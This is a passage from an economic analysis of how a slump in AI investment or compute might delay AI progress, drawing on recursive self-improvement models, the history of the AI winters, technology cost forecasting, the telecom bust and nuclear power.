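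Restrictions that governments adopt during a slump could also outlast it. According to figures from The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years, less than half of what the four largest hyperscalers spent in the third quarter of 2026. These cancellations came during the boom, so they show that opposition can stop construction but not that a slump strengthens the opposition. A slump might weaken the industry's political influence, or it might calm the opposition because companies would be building less.

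The effect of a restriction also depends on its form. A rule that adds a year to every planning application causes a constant delay, whereas a fixed cap on data centres' electricity use would slow growth for as long as it lasted, because once the cap was reached, companies could add compute only by using more efficient chips.

### What could speed up recovery

When a boom ends, its equipment remains, and new users may get it cheaply, as they did with the telecom networks of the 1990s. AI chips lose their value faster than cables in the ground. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, a new chip will do 3.3 times as much work per dollar as one bought three years earlier. Idle chips would help most in the first year or two, while buildings and grid connections would stay useful for longer. There is little sign of idle capacity so far. CoreWeave's customers have increased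 their orders, and cloud sales at Amazon and Google are growing fast.

Ideas can also accumulate while hardware is scarce, as unadopted technologies did after 2008. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of the available training compute. Suppose a company starts with algorithms and compute in balance. Compute then stops growing for two years, while researchers keep making algorithms three times as efficient each year. Capability does not improve during those two years, so AI is two years behind when compute starts growing fivefold a year again.

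The company can now use the improvements it has stored up, and its effective compute grows 25-fold a year instead of the usual 15-fold. The store runs out after a little over four years, and by then the delay has shrunk to 1.2 years. This is a best case, because it assumes researchers can keep finding improvements at full speed without more compute. Nobody has measured how many untried ideas AI companies have in reserve.

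Scarcity also gives researchers a reason to look for methods that use less compute. DeepSeek's efficient models are weak evidence of this, since the company could also learn from competitors with more chips. Economists have broader evidence that companies replace scarce inputs more easily over long periods than within a year. The researcher Tom Davidson discusses this evidence in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), along with Charles Jones's explanation that companies eventually invent production methods to suit the inputs they have.

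Cash-rich companies can keep buying chips when others cannot, although Amazon and Alphabet were already investing more than their operations brought in. Governments can shorten a general slump, as the United States did after 1982. That would be harder now because the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates to fight inflation. No government has yet spent on AI compute nearly as fast as the hyperscalers.

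Continued spending in China could limit the global delay. If Chinese developers were 20 months behind in compute and kept increasing theirs at the usual rate while everyone else's stayed flat, they would catch up in 20 months. But there is no good evidence that they could sustain that rate under export controls.

### When AI does the research

AI systems already do some AI research, so a cut in compute reduces the labor available for research as well as the number of experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

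Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, and its AI systems do as much work as another 1,000. It then loses half its compute, which halves both its experiments and its AI workforce. If labour and experiments are equally important and their elasticity of substitution is 1, research effort falls by 39 percent. It would fall by 29 percent with only human researchers, and by 50 percent with only AI researchers.

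However, AI workers are much easier to replace than the scientists German universities lost after 1933. A company that gets its compute back can almost immediately run as many copies of its models as before. Automation should therefore make a compute shock more damaging while it lasts but easier to recover from.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI research also creates a feedback loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. For that, the feedback has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They estimate its strength by multiplying three numbers:

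return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling algorithmic efficiency is also estimated to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. The feedback is therefore strong enough if those 7 points also triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

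The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole increase came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

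The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the real gain per point may be below 9 percent. But the 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the feedback would already be strong enough. If research effort is also growing faster, as OpenAI's use of AI coders suggests, the threshold rises.

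Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They think an acceleration could stall for lack of data or compute, but they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. It could also stall if AI improves only some parts of the process. For example, if training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute and AI can speed up only one, training would be at most twice as efficient, even if that step came to need no compute.

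Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent per point, it would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as without it. But progress would still depend on growth in outside inputs, so weak feedback cannot prevent a lasting slowdown. If that growth halved permanently, the rate of progress would eventually halve too.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

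Even an unlimited number of AI researchers might make little progress if they had too few chips for their experiments. Critics at Epoch AI support this objection with evidence from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, so extra workers are of limited use without extra machines. If AI research is similar, it cannot exceed a certain speed without more compute.

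The table gives this maximum relative to the current pace, assuming, as Davidson does, that labour and compute are equally important today. The last column applies the same formula to a company that has lost 90% of its compute.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed with today's compute | Maximum speed with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the current pace | 0.2 times |
| 0.7 | About 6 times | About 0.6 times |
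| 0.83 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times | About 10 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while automating research could increase labour many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

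Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Critics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

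This is a good argument against a strict limit, but the rest of his case relies heavily on intuition. He rejects the lower elasticities partly because a maximum of less than 10 times the current pace seems implausible to him, which is close to what the critics dispute. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies are consistent with both strong and weak substitution, so they do not settle the question.

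Another objection is that labour may be too small a part of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) assumes that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, the return to research falls to about a third of its usual value, which is well below 1. That makes self-sustaining acceleration much harder, though still possible if AI labour grows fast enough.

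Davidson calls his analysis rough. Once AI has automated AI research, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. His case is weaker for a company that has just lost most of its chips. At an elasticity of 0.83, the bottom of his range, AI researchers could still speed up progress to about three times its current pace after a tenfold cut in compute. At the manufacturing figure of 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not restore the current pace.

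### A shock before or after the loop takes off

If the feedback is already self-sustaining, a shock may cause only a limited delay even if compute never recovers. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in AI would take 12 months and each later one half as long as the one before, so that all of them together would take less than 24 months. If a compute shock permanently halves the speed of research, each improvement takes twice as long, but all of them still arrive within 48 months. The table compares this with steady progress, in which every tenfold improvement would take 12 months without the shock.

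| Tenfold improvements | Delay with steady progress | Delay with self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 36 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 48 months | 22.5 months |

The delay keeps growing if progress is steady. If acceleration is self-sustaining, the delay never exceeds 24 months, because AI researchers supply the growth that compute no longer provides. In practice, physical limits or a shortage of data would eventually end the acceleration.

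A shock can do much more harm if it comes before AI is capable enough to speed up its own development. If compute stops growing then, AI may take years to reach that point, and new ideas get harder to find in the meantime. In the AI Futures runs, a freeze in 2027 caused a delay of about nine years, while a freeze in 2029 caused a delay of only about one year.

A large enough shock could also stop an acceleration that has already begun. With fewer chips, experiments may become the bottleneck, and each improvement in AI then adds less to research. The acceleration may also depend on money. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. This financial feedback can make the loop self-sustaining when the research feedback alone is too weak. A credit squeeze or a collapse in AI prices would weaken the financial feedback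 and could leave the two combined too weak to sustain the loop.

It may be hard to tell which side of the threshold AI is on when a shock hits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model of the same feedback to show that AI can enter the self-amplifying stage before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid even if AI has not entered that stage. Anthropic's recent acceleration therefore does not prove that its research could keep speeding up without more compute. A better test would be whether each new model increases research output by more than the one before, with compute and human staff held constant.

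## The AI winters

AI research has been through two long contractions in funding, known as AI winters, and later advanced faster than ever. Computers became steadily cheaper throughout both winters because most buyers had no interest in AI. Today, AI companies are the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so the winters may be weaker evidence than often assumed that the field recovers from funding shocks.

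### Translation, Lighthill and the Pentagon

The first contraction began with machine translation, which US agencies had funded since the 1950s in the hope of translating Russian automatically. In 1966 a government panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Its report, the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, put ten years of research spending at about $20 million, more than the government paid for translation in a year. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful.

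The Air Force, the biggest funder of machine translation research with nearly half the total, may have been losing patience before ALPAC's report came out. An appendix to the report, published by the National Academies, shows that the Air Force cut its spending from $2.05 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Its spending had also dropped steeply around 1960 and then recovered, so the second cut might have been temporary too if the report had been more favorable.

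In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that no part of AI had produced the impact its researchers had promised. The government ended support for AI at most universities and did not fund it on a large scale again until 1983, when it launched the £350 million Alvey programme. The historian Thomas Haigh says in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Lighthill's sponsors wanted to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

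American AI research depended heavily on funding from the defence agency ARPA (now DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. ARPA had asked for little in return. For example, one computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use, and the following year the agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech research at Carnegie Mellon University.

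Haigh argues that these cuts did not amount to a winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year, compared with 19 percent a year over the previous four years. Joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of research. But they make it hard to believe that the whole field scattered. The cuts mostly affected a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the field's memoirs.

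### Lisp machines and expert systems

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Japan set aside about $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

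Many AI researchers worked on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the field's main programming language. The Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun became a cheaper way to run the same programs.

Expert systems also disappointed their buyers. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, then found they had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this, which few companies could afford. At the end of 1987 Strategic Computing ended its main project, a self-driving military vehicle, partly because of wider budget cuts. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

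This contraction was deeper and lasted longer. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established academics left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising.

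For researchers, this was a funding shock without a compute shock. The cheap workstations that ruined the makers of Lisp machines also gave laboratories more computing power for their money.

### Did progress slow?

Conference attendance measures how popular AI was, not how capable. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest thing to a continuous record of the technology, estimating the compute used to train notable AI systems since 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, and a single trend explains 77 percent of the variation.

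The record for those 58 years contains only 19 systems, about one every three years, which is too few to establish that progress was steady through both winters. At that rate, the period from 1974 to 1980, the usual dates for the first winter, would contain about two systems. Growth could have stopped for several years without showing in the data.

Computer chess also kept improving. MIT's Mac Hack could beat ordinary amateurs in the late 1960s, Bell Labs' Belle reached master strength in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. These results rule out a halt of several decades, but a few milestones can't show whether ratings rose more slowly during the winters than they would have otherwise.

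Speech recognition error rates are no more conclusive, because researchers kept moving to larger vocabularies and more natural speech. An error rate for isolated words from a short list cannot be compared with one for ordinary conversation.

Speed is a rough alternative measure. In 1984, an IBM system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but it took a mainframe all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. If "all night" means eight hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say, processing became nearly 6,000 times faster. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would account for a factor of about 180 over 15 years. Better methods would then have contributed a factor of about 30, and probably more, since a home computer is much smaller than a mainframe.

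Researchers were still finding better methods at the lowest point of the second winter. But chess and speech research both had funding from rich companies, and IBM did not regard its speech work as AI, which may have protected it. For fields that relied on public grants, such as machine translation after ALPAC, there is too little evidence to tell how much progress was lost.

### Who paid for the computers

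Progress most likely resumed because computers had become far cheaper in the meantime. AI researchers had paid for very little of the work that made them cheaper. The ALPAC report noted that the computer industry had developed machines with its own money.

The government's part was larger than that remark suggests. In the 1950s IBM earned more from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air-defence network, than from its standard computers. SAGE also pioneered a type of memory that spread quickly through the industry, and ARPA-funded research on sharing a computer between many users led to commercial products, according to the National Academies. Later, most of the industry's money came from businesses, households and gamers. AI remained a small part of the market throughout. By 1988, manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines in total, while personal computers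 were selling in the millions every year.

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. A laboratory that lost nine tenths of its budget would regain its old computing power in less than seven years, even if none of the money came back. It could eventually run any experiment it once couldn't afford, but it would still be behind where it would have been without the cut, since its rivals' computers would have improved too.

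### Neural networks

The Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s with US Navy money, learned to recognise simple images by adjusting 512 numerical weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with only one layer of weights could recognise a very limited range of patterns, and most computer scientists lost interest in neural networks.

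In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. It traces errors in the output back through the network to find how each weight should change. The method needed a lot of data and computing power, so its first practical successes were in narrow tasks. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 the technology was in commercial machines that read cheques.

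Neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s, though small groups in places such as Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. They had trained it on graphics chips, which demand from gamers had made cheap and powerful, and it easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to double about every six months around this time. It grew this fast because AI developers, who had relied on hardware getting cheaper, now also spent more.

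### Did the winters cost decades?

Neural networks might have succeeded much earlier if the winters had not driven researchers away and given the subject a bad name. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a speech-recognition system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade, which suggests that a good method had been neglected. The stigma lasted until at least 2011, when a major European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists and few were interested.

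Neural networks had fallen out of favour long before the crash of 1987. The leading AI textbooks of 1977 and 1983 ignored or dismissed them, and the money of the 1980s boom went mainly to expert systems. The crash helped in one respect, because it weakened expert systems, which had crowded out other approaches. At the University of Manchester, neural networks entered the main AI course in the mid-1990s, in the middle of the second winter.

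The hardware also limits how much neglect could have delayed progress. Researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips by 2006, six years before AlexNet. With more people and money, someone might have achieved a similar result a few years earlier. A delay of several decades is much less plausible, at least for image recognition. Machine translation may have been delayed longer, since it went without substantial American funding for twenty years, but the statistical methods that eventually worked also needed large amounts of text and computing power.

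### Could more money have replaced better hardware?

Training AlexNet took roughly 5×10¹⁷ operations. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do at most about 2 billion a second, so that one run would have taken it about eight years. Researchers would also have needed many trial runs to find the right design, and more than a million labelled photographs, which were very hard to collect before the web.

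More spending can still put a laboratory somewhat ahead of the trend. If computing costs halve every two years, spending ten times as much gives a laboratory the computing power its present budget would buy in six and a half years, and spending a hundred times as much puts it 13 years ahead. IBM did something similar in speech recognition when it let a mainframe run all night on one sentence. IBM also had a rare supply of text, including 100 million words of legal documents it had digitized for its defense in an antitrust case.

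Strategic Computing tested the idea on a larger scale. Its planners assumed that the AI methods of 1983 would work once computers were fast enough, and also funded research on faster computers. Speech recognition progressed well, but most of the AI projects disappointed. The programme relied largely on expert systems, which suggests that extra money in the 1980s would mostly have gone to the wrong methods. Its failure therefore doesn't show what $1 billion would have achieved with neural networks.

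### AI now pays for its own chips

The graphics chips that trained AlexNet existed because of video games. Nvidia, which made them, earned 93 percent of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to 25 October 2026 ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The share was 90 percent a year earlier ($51.2 billion of $57.0 billion; NVIDIA, 2025). Most of these sales are for AI, though data centres do other work too.

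The sell-off has not visibly reduced demand so far. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If AI funding did collapse, however, chip-makers would lose their most important source of money for new designs and factories, and the earlier winters would be a much less reassuring precedent. Researchers who lost their funding in 1974 or 1987 could wait for cheaper computers because other customers kept buying them, whereas a collapse now might also slow the improvement of computers.

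Suppose a collapse halved the rate at which chips improve, measured on a logarithmic scale, for five years. A dollar would then buy 2.7 times as much computing power at the end of the five years as at the start, instead of the 7.3 times it would buy at the usual 49 percent a year. Hardware would be two and a half years behind, on top of any delay from buying fewer chips. The gap would keep growing only if AI spending stayed too low to support the old pace of chip development.

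A moderate fall in sales would probably have a smaller effect. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue halved, its total revenue would be about $62 billion a quarter, more than it was a year ago. Its operating expenses, including research, were then only $5.8 billion a quarter, so it could still afford to design new chips.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are a bigger problem. They have risen to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory, and $203 billion of that falls due in the financial year that starts in early 2027. The $203 billion is 44 percent of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate, but would be 82 percent if data-centre sales halved. Nvidia would then probably order much less for later years, and its suppliers would have less reason to build factories. Progress would not stop, because makers of phones and personal computers would still want better chips. But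 they may not be able to replace AI's spending now that clock speeds no longer rise and each improvement is expensive.

The strongest reason to expect a milder outcome is that AI now has paying customers. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to its funders: a few laboratories did most of the work, those laboratories needed expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The first two are true again today, but Anthropic's revenue shows that the third isn't. Even if investors withdrew, customers would keep paying for some of the chips.

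Customers can leave too. By 1985, companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, but most of that market disappeared within a few years. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both grew out of ambitious research and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time, but companies found databases useful enough to keep buying them, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

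So far, AI looks more like databases. Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending, whereas buyers of expert systems gave up once they saw the cost of maintaining them. But OpenAI's revenue has stalled, and customers have not yet had to pay prices that would cover the full cost of the industry's expansion. If customers keep paying through a downturn, their spending will fund chip development even if investors lose confidence, though with much less money than today's boom provides.

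## Slowdowns in other technologies

Two AI winters are too few to show how technologies usually respond to a shock. Cost records for dozens of other products, from memory chips to industrial chemicals, suggest a constant delay, in which a product that falls behind its cost trend tends to stay behind but then improves at its old rate. The picture is more mixed for four famous slowdowns: telecoms after 2000, nuclear power after the 1970s, processor clock speeds after 2004 and the US economy in the 1930s.

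### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two ways of describing a technology whose cost falls exponentially. In one, costs scatter around a fixed trend line. A bad year has no effect on the next one, so the technology always recovers fully. The other is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (mu) is its average yearly change, and n is that year's shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so only later chance shocks can offset an earlier one. But the average rate of improvement stays at μ, so a setback delays progress by a constant amount.

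Solar panels became about 10 percent cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013. If a shortage leaves them 20 percent more expensive than expected, their price is ln 1.2/0.10 ≈ 1.8 years behind the trend. If prices follow a random walk, that delay persists.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one they pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. If shocks accumulate, the average squared error of a forecast should grow roughly in proportion to

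τ + τ²/m

where τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from a wrong estimate of the trend. The actual errors grew at about this rate. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted trend line, especially a few years ahead. After a slump, then, a forecaster should usually extend the old growth rate from the current level, and not expect a return to the old line.

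The formula also shows why short records are a problem. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five years of data, the two terms are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the squared error comes from not knowing the trend. METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, so even without a shock, most of the squared error in a ten-year forecast based on it would also come from not knowing the trend.

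### Do shocks fade or grow?

The technologies seem to have done slightly worse than a simple random walk implies. Farmer and Lafond also tried a version in which a fraction θ of each shock repeats the following year. If θ is −1, the technology recovers fully after a year; if it is zero, the shock stays the same size; and if it is positive, the shock grows. The value that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63, which means that a shock that raises costs by 10 percent in its first year eventually raises them by about 17 percent.

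The exact value of θ is doubtful. Estimating it separately for each technology gives an average of only 0.27, and averaging prices over each year can make θ look positive when it isn't. Farmer and Lafond set aside the values for eight technologies, all at the extremes of +1 or −1, as likely errors. Five of the eight were at −1, the value a full recovery would give, but most of the records are too short to tell whether these five really recovered.

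Technologies can sometimes catch up after a slowdown, as solar panels did. In the mid-2000s, a shortage of purified silicon kept panel prices high for several years. Prices fell unusually fast once new factories opened, because manufacturers had kept improving their methods and the shortage was no longer inflating prices.

A loss of a given size delays fast-improving technologies less than slow ones, but technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. A typical yearly shock sets transistors back by about six months, memory chips by ten months and solar panels by a year and a half. Across all 53 technologies, the fitted relationship implies a typical delay of around a year, whether costs fall by 5 percent a year or by 40 percent. AI's speed may therefore protect it less than it would if all technologies had shocks of the same size.

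### What the cost records leave out

The sample of 53 technologies favours successful ones. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They also used whatever data they could find, and products that customers abandoned rarely have 20-year cost records. The sample can therefore show how successful technologies absorb shocks, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a shock ends a technology's success.

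Chemicals and metals make up about three quarters of the sample, and many of the chemical records end in the early 1970s. Most of the shocks were ordinary bad years, much smaller than the loss of half an industry's funding. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, which could indicate slower growth, though few records are long enough to test this. But forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 years of past data instead of five. If growth rates often changed permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

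Their model also assumes that progress comes with time. In Wright's law, an older alternative, progress comes with production. Each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, an industry that has made 100 units would cut its costs by 20 percent by making another 100. If a slump limits it to 50 more, costs fall by only 12 percent. Under Wright's law, a loss of orders would therefore slow progress directly, much as a loss of experiment compute does in the models of AI.

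The two laws are hard to distinguish using cost records, because production also usually grows at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Only a sharp departure from an industry's production trend can show which law is right, so individual slumps are worth studying even though there are few of them.

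### Fifty-one innovations and 37 bubbles

Share-price bubbles are common around new technologies. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 37 cases, or 73 percent, the shares of the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly and then fell. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. Companies also sold more new shares when the bubble was larger.

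Investors who held the shares from the beginning of a bubble to its end did better than the market. Sorescu and colleagues take this as a sign that the innovations were valuable despite the bubbles. People who bought late could still have lost heavily. If a share rises from $100 to $300 and falls back to $130, the earliest investors gain 30 percent, and those who bought at the top lose 57 percent.

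This research measures share prices and money raised, not technical progress, though it is often cited to show that technologies survive their bubbles. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), adds that the new capital was accompanied by greater awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst, but awareness isn't technical progress either. The sample is also limited to major innovations, so it leaves out technologies that attracted a lot of money and came to nothing. On this evidence, a bubble in AI shares would be normal for an important technology, but the 37 cases don't show how much the crashes delayed the technologies.

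Share prices can crash even when investors have been rational. Pastor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which bubbles appear because the risk changes. While a technology is small, investors can spread its risk by owning other assets. If it succeeds and the whole economy comes to depend on it, they can no longer avoid the risk and will pay less for the shares, so the technology's success is part of the reason prices fall.

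The economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may benefit society because they direct money to innovation, which is otherwise chronically underfunded. If so, some of the money a technology loses in a crash is money it would never have received without the mania. A forecaster who uses the peak of the boom as the baseline would then overstate how much the crash delayed the technology.

### The telecom bust

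The telecom boom is the closest precedent for today's data centres, because companies borrowed heavily to build networks before they had enough customers to use them. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and says new technology and new regulation made demand very hard to forecast. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that employment in the US telecom industry grew by 36 percent between January 1996 and March 2001.

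*Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that capital investment fell by half during the contraction and that the US telecom industry lost more than 180,000 jobs and over $1 trillion in share value. But spending on long-distance networks had grown by 29 percent a year from 1996 to 2001, or about 3.6-fold in total. If that spending also halved, it was still nearly 80 percent above its 1996 level.

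Long-distance, mobile and data traffic all kept growing at double-digit rates through the bust, and the number of internet subscribers rose by about 20 million in 2001. In *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015), Peter Winzer of Bell Labs puts the typical growth of North American internet traffic since the late 1990s at close to 60 percent a year. The bust caused little or no visible delay in traffic growth.

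Traffic could keep growing because the cables were already in the ground. According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, some carriers were using less than a tenth of their fibre, and engineers had designed it to last 25 or 30 years. Low use in the first few years was partly deliberate, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibre in it.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, estimates that 85 to 95 percent of the fibre was idle at the peak and that it took about a decade to absorb. A rough calculation supports the decade estimate. With traffic growing 60 percent a year, a network that was 90 percent idle would fill in less than five years if the capacity of each fibre stayed the same. But better equipment let each fibre carry about ten times as much by the end of the decade, so the number of fibres needed grew by only about 27 percent a year. At that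 rate, the network would fill in about ten years.

AI chips would not last through a glut that long. The comparison also fits less well while AI companies are short of chips. Croucher points out that the telecom networks were still put to use, but many of the companies that built them failed.

### Did the bust slow optical research?

Growth in the capacity of a single optical fibre did slow. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that capacity rose 10,000-fold in three decades, but only tenfold in the last. Capacity therefore rose a thousandfold in the first two decades, or about 41 percent a year, compared with 26 percent a year in the last decade, which included the bust. On a logarithmic scale, growth slowed by a third.

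The bust is a plausible cause. Noam writes that telecom research "withered", and a company with miles of idle fibre has little reason to pay for equipment that sends more data through each strand. But the technology was also approaching a physical limit. Noise and distortion restrict how much information a fibre of a given length can carry, and by 2015 Winzer expected network operators to want systems that this limit made impossible. Growth after 2000 would be slower under either explanation, so the capacity figures aren't enough to distinguish them.

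Staffing figures are just as hard to interpret. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) reports that the companies descended from the Bell telephone monopoly had about 1,920 researchers in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Much of this 18 percent drop probably came before the worst of the bust. The Council traces the shift from long-term to short-term research back to 1984, when the government broke up the monopoly whose telephone revenues had paid for Bell Labs. It warned in 2006 that the United States might run out of new ideas in the field within a decade.

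Optical research had not run out of ideas by 2015. Coherent detection, which reads more from a light wave than its brightness, was a popular research subject in the 1980s. Engineers abandoned it in the early 1990s, when better amplifiers made it unnecessary, and revived it in the 2000s because the computer industry's digital chips had become fast enough to process the signals.

Noam argues more broadly that such busts recur. Networks cost a lot to build and very little to run, and new capacity takes years to arrive, so companies repeatedly build too much and then cut prices until some of them fail. AI data centres share some of these features, although their electricity and short-lived chips make them more expensive to run. If AI went through such cycles, the delays would add up. If a bust delayed progress by one year in every five, each bust would look like a constant delay, but over several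 decades AI would advance at four fifths of its usual pace.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a technology that slowed and did not return to its earlier trend. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and cancelled more than 100 existing orders. Dozens of reactors already under construction still opened in the 1980s.

Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new US reactors generally rose by a factor of two or three over the period they examined, while solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper. For several decades, experts underestimated nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three.

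The collapse in reactor orders cannot explain all of the rise in US nuclear construction costs. Costs began to rise while the industry was still building many reactors and gaining experience, and rising costs were one reason utilities stopped ordering. The loss of orders then scattered experienced teams, which made each new reactor harder to build. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia fit this explanation. They were the first in decades that an American utility had both ordered and finished, and they opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate.

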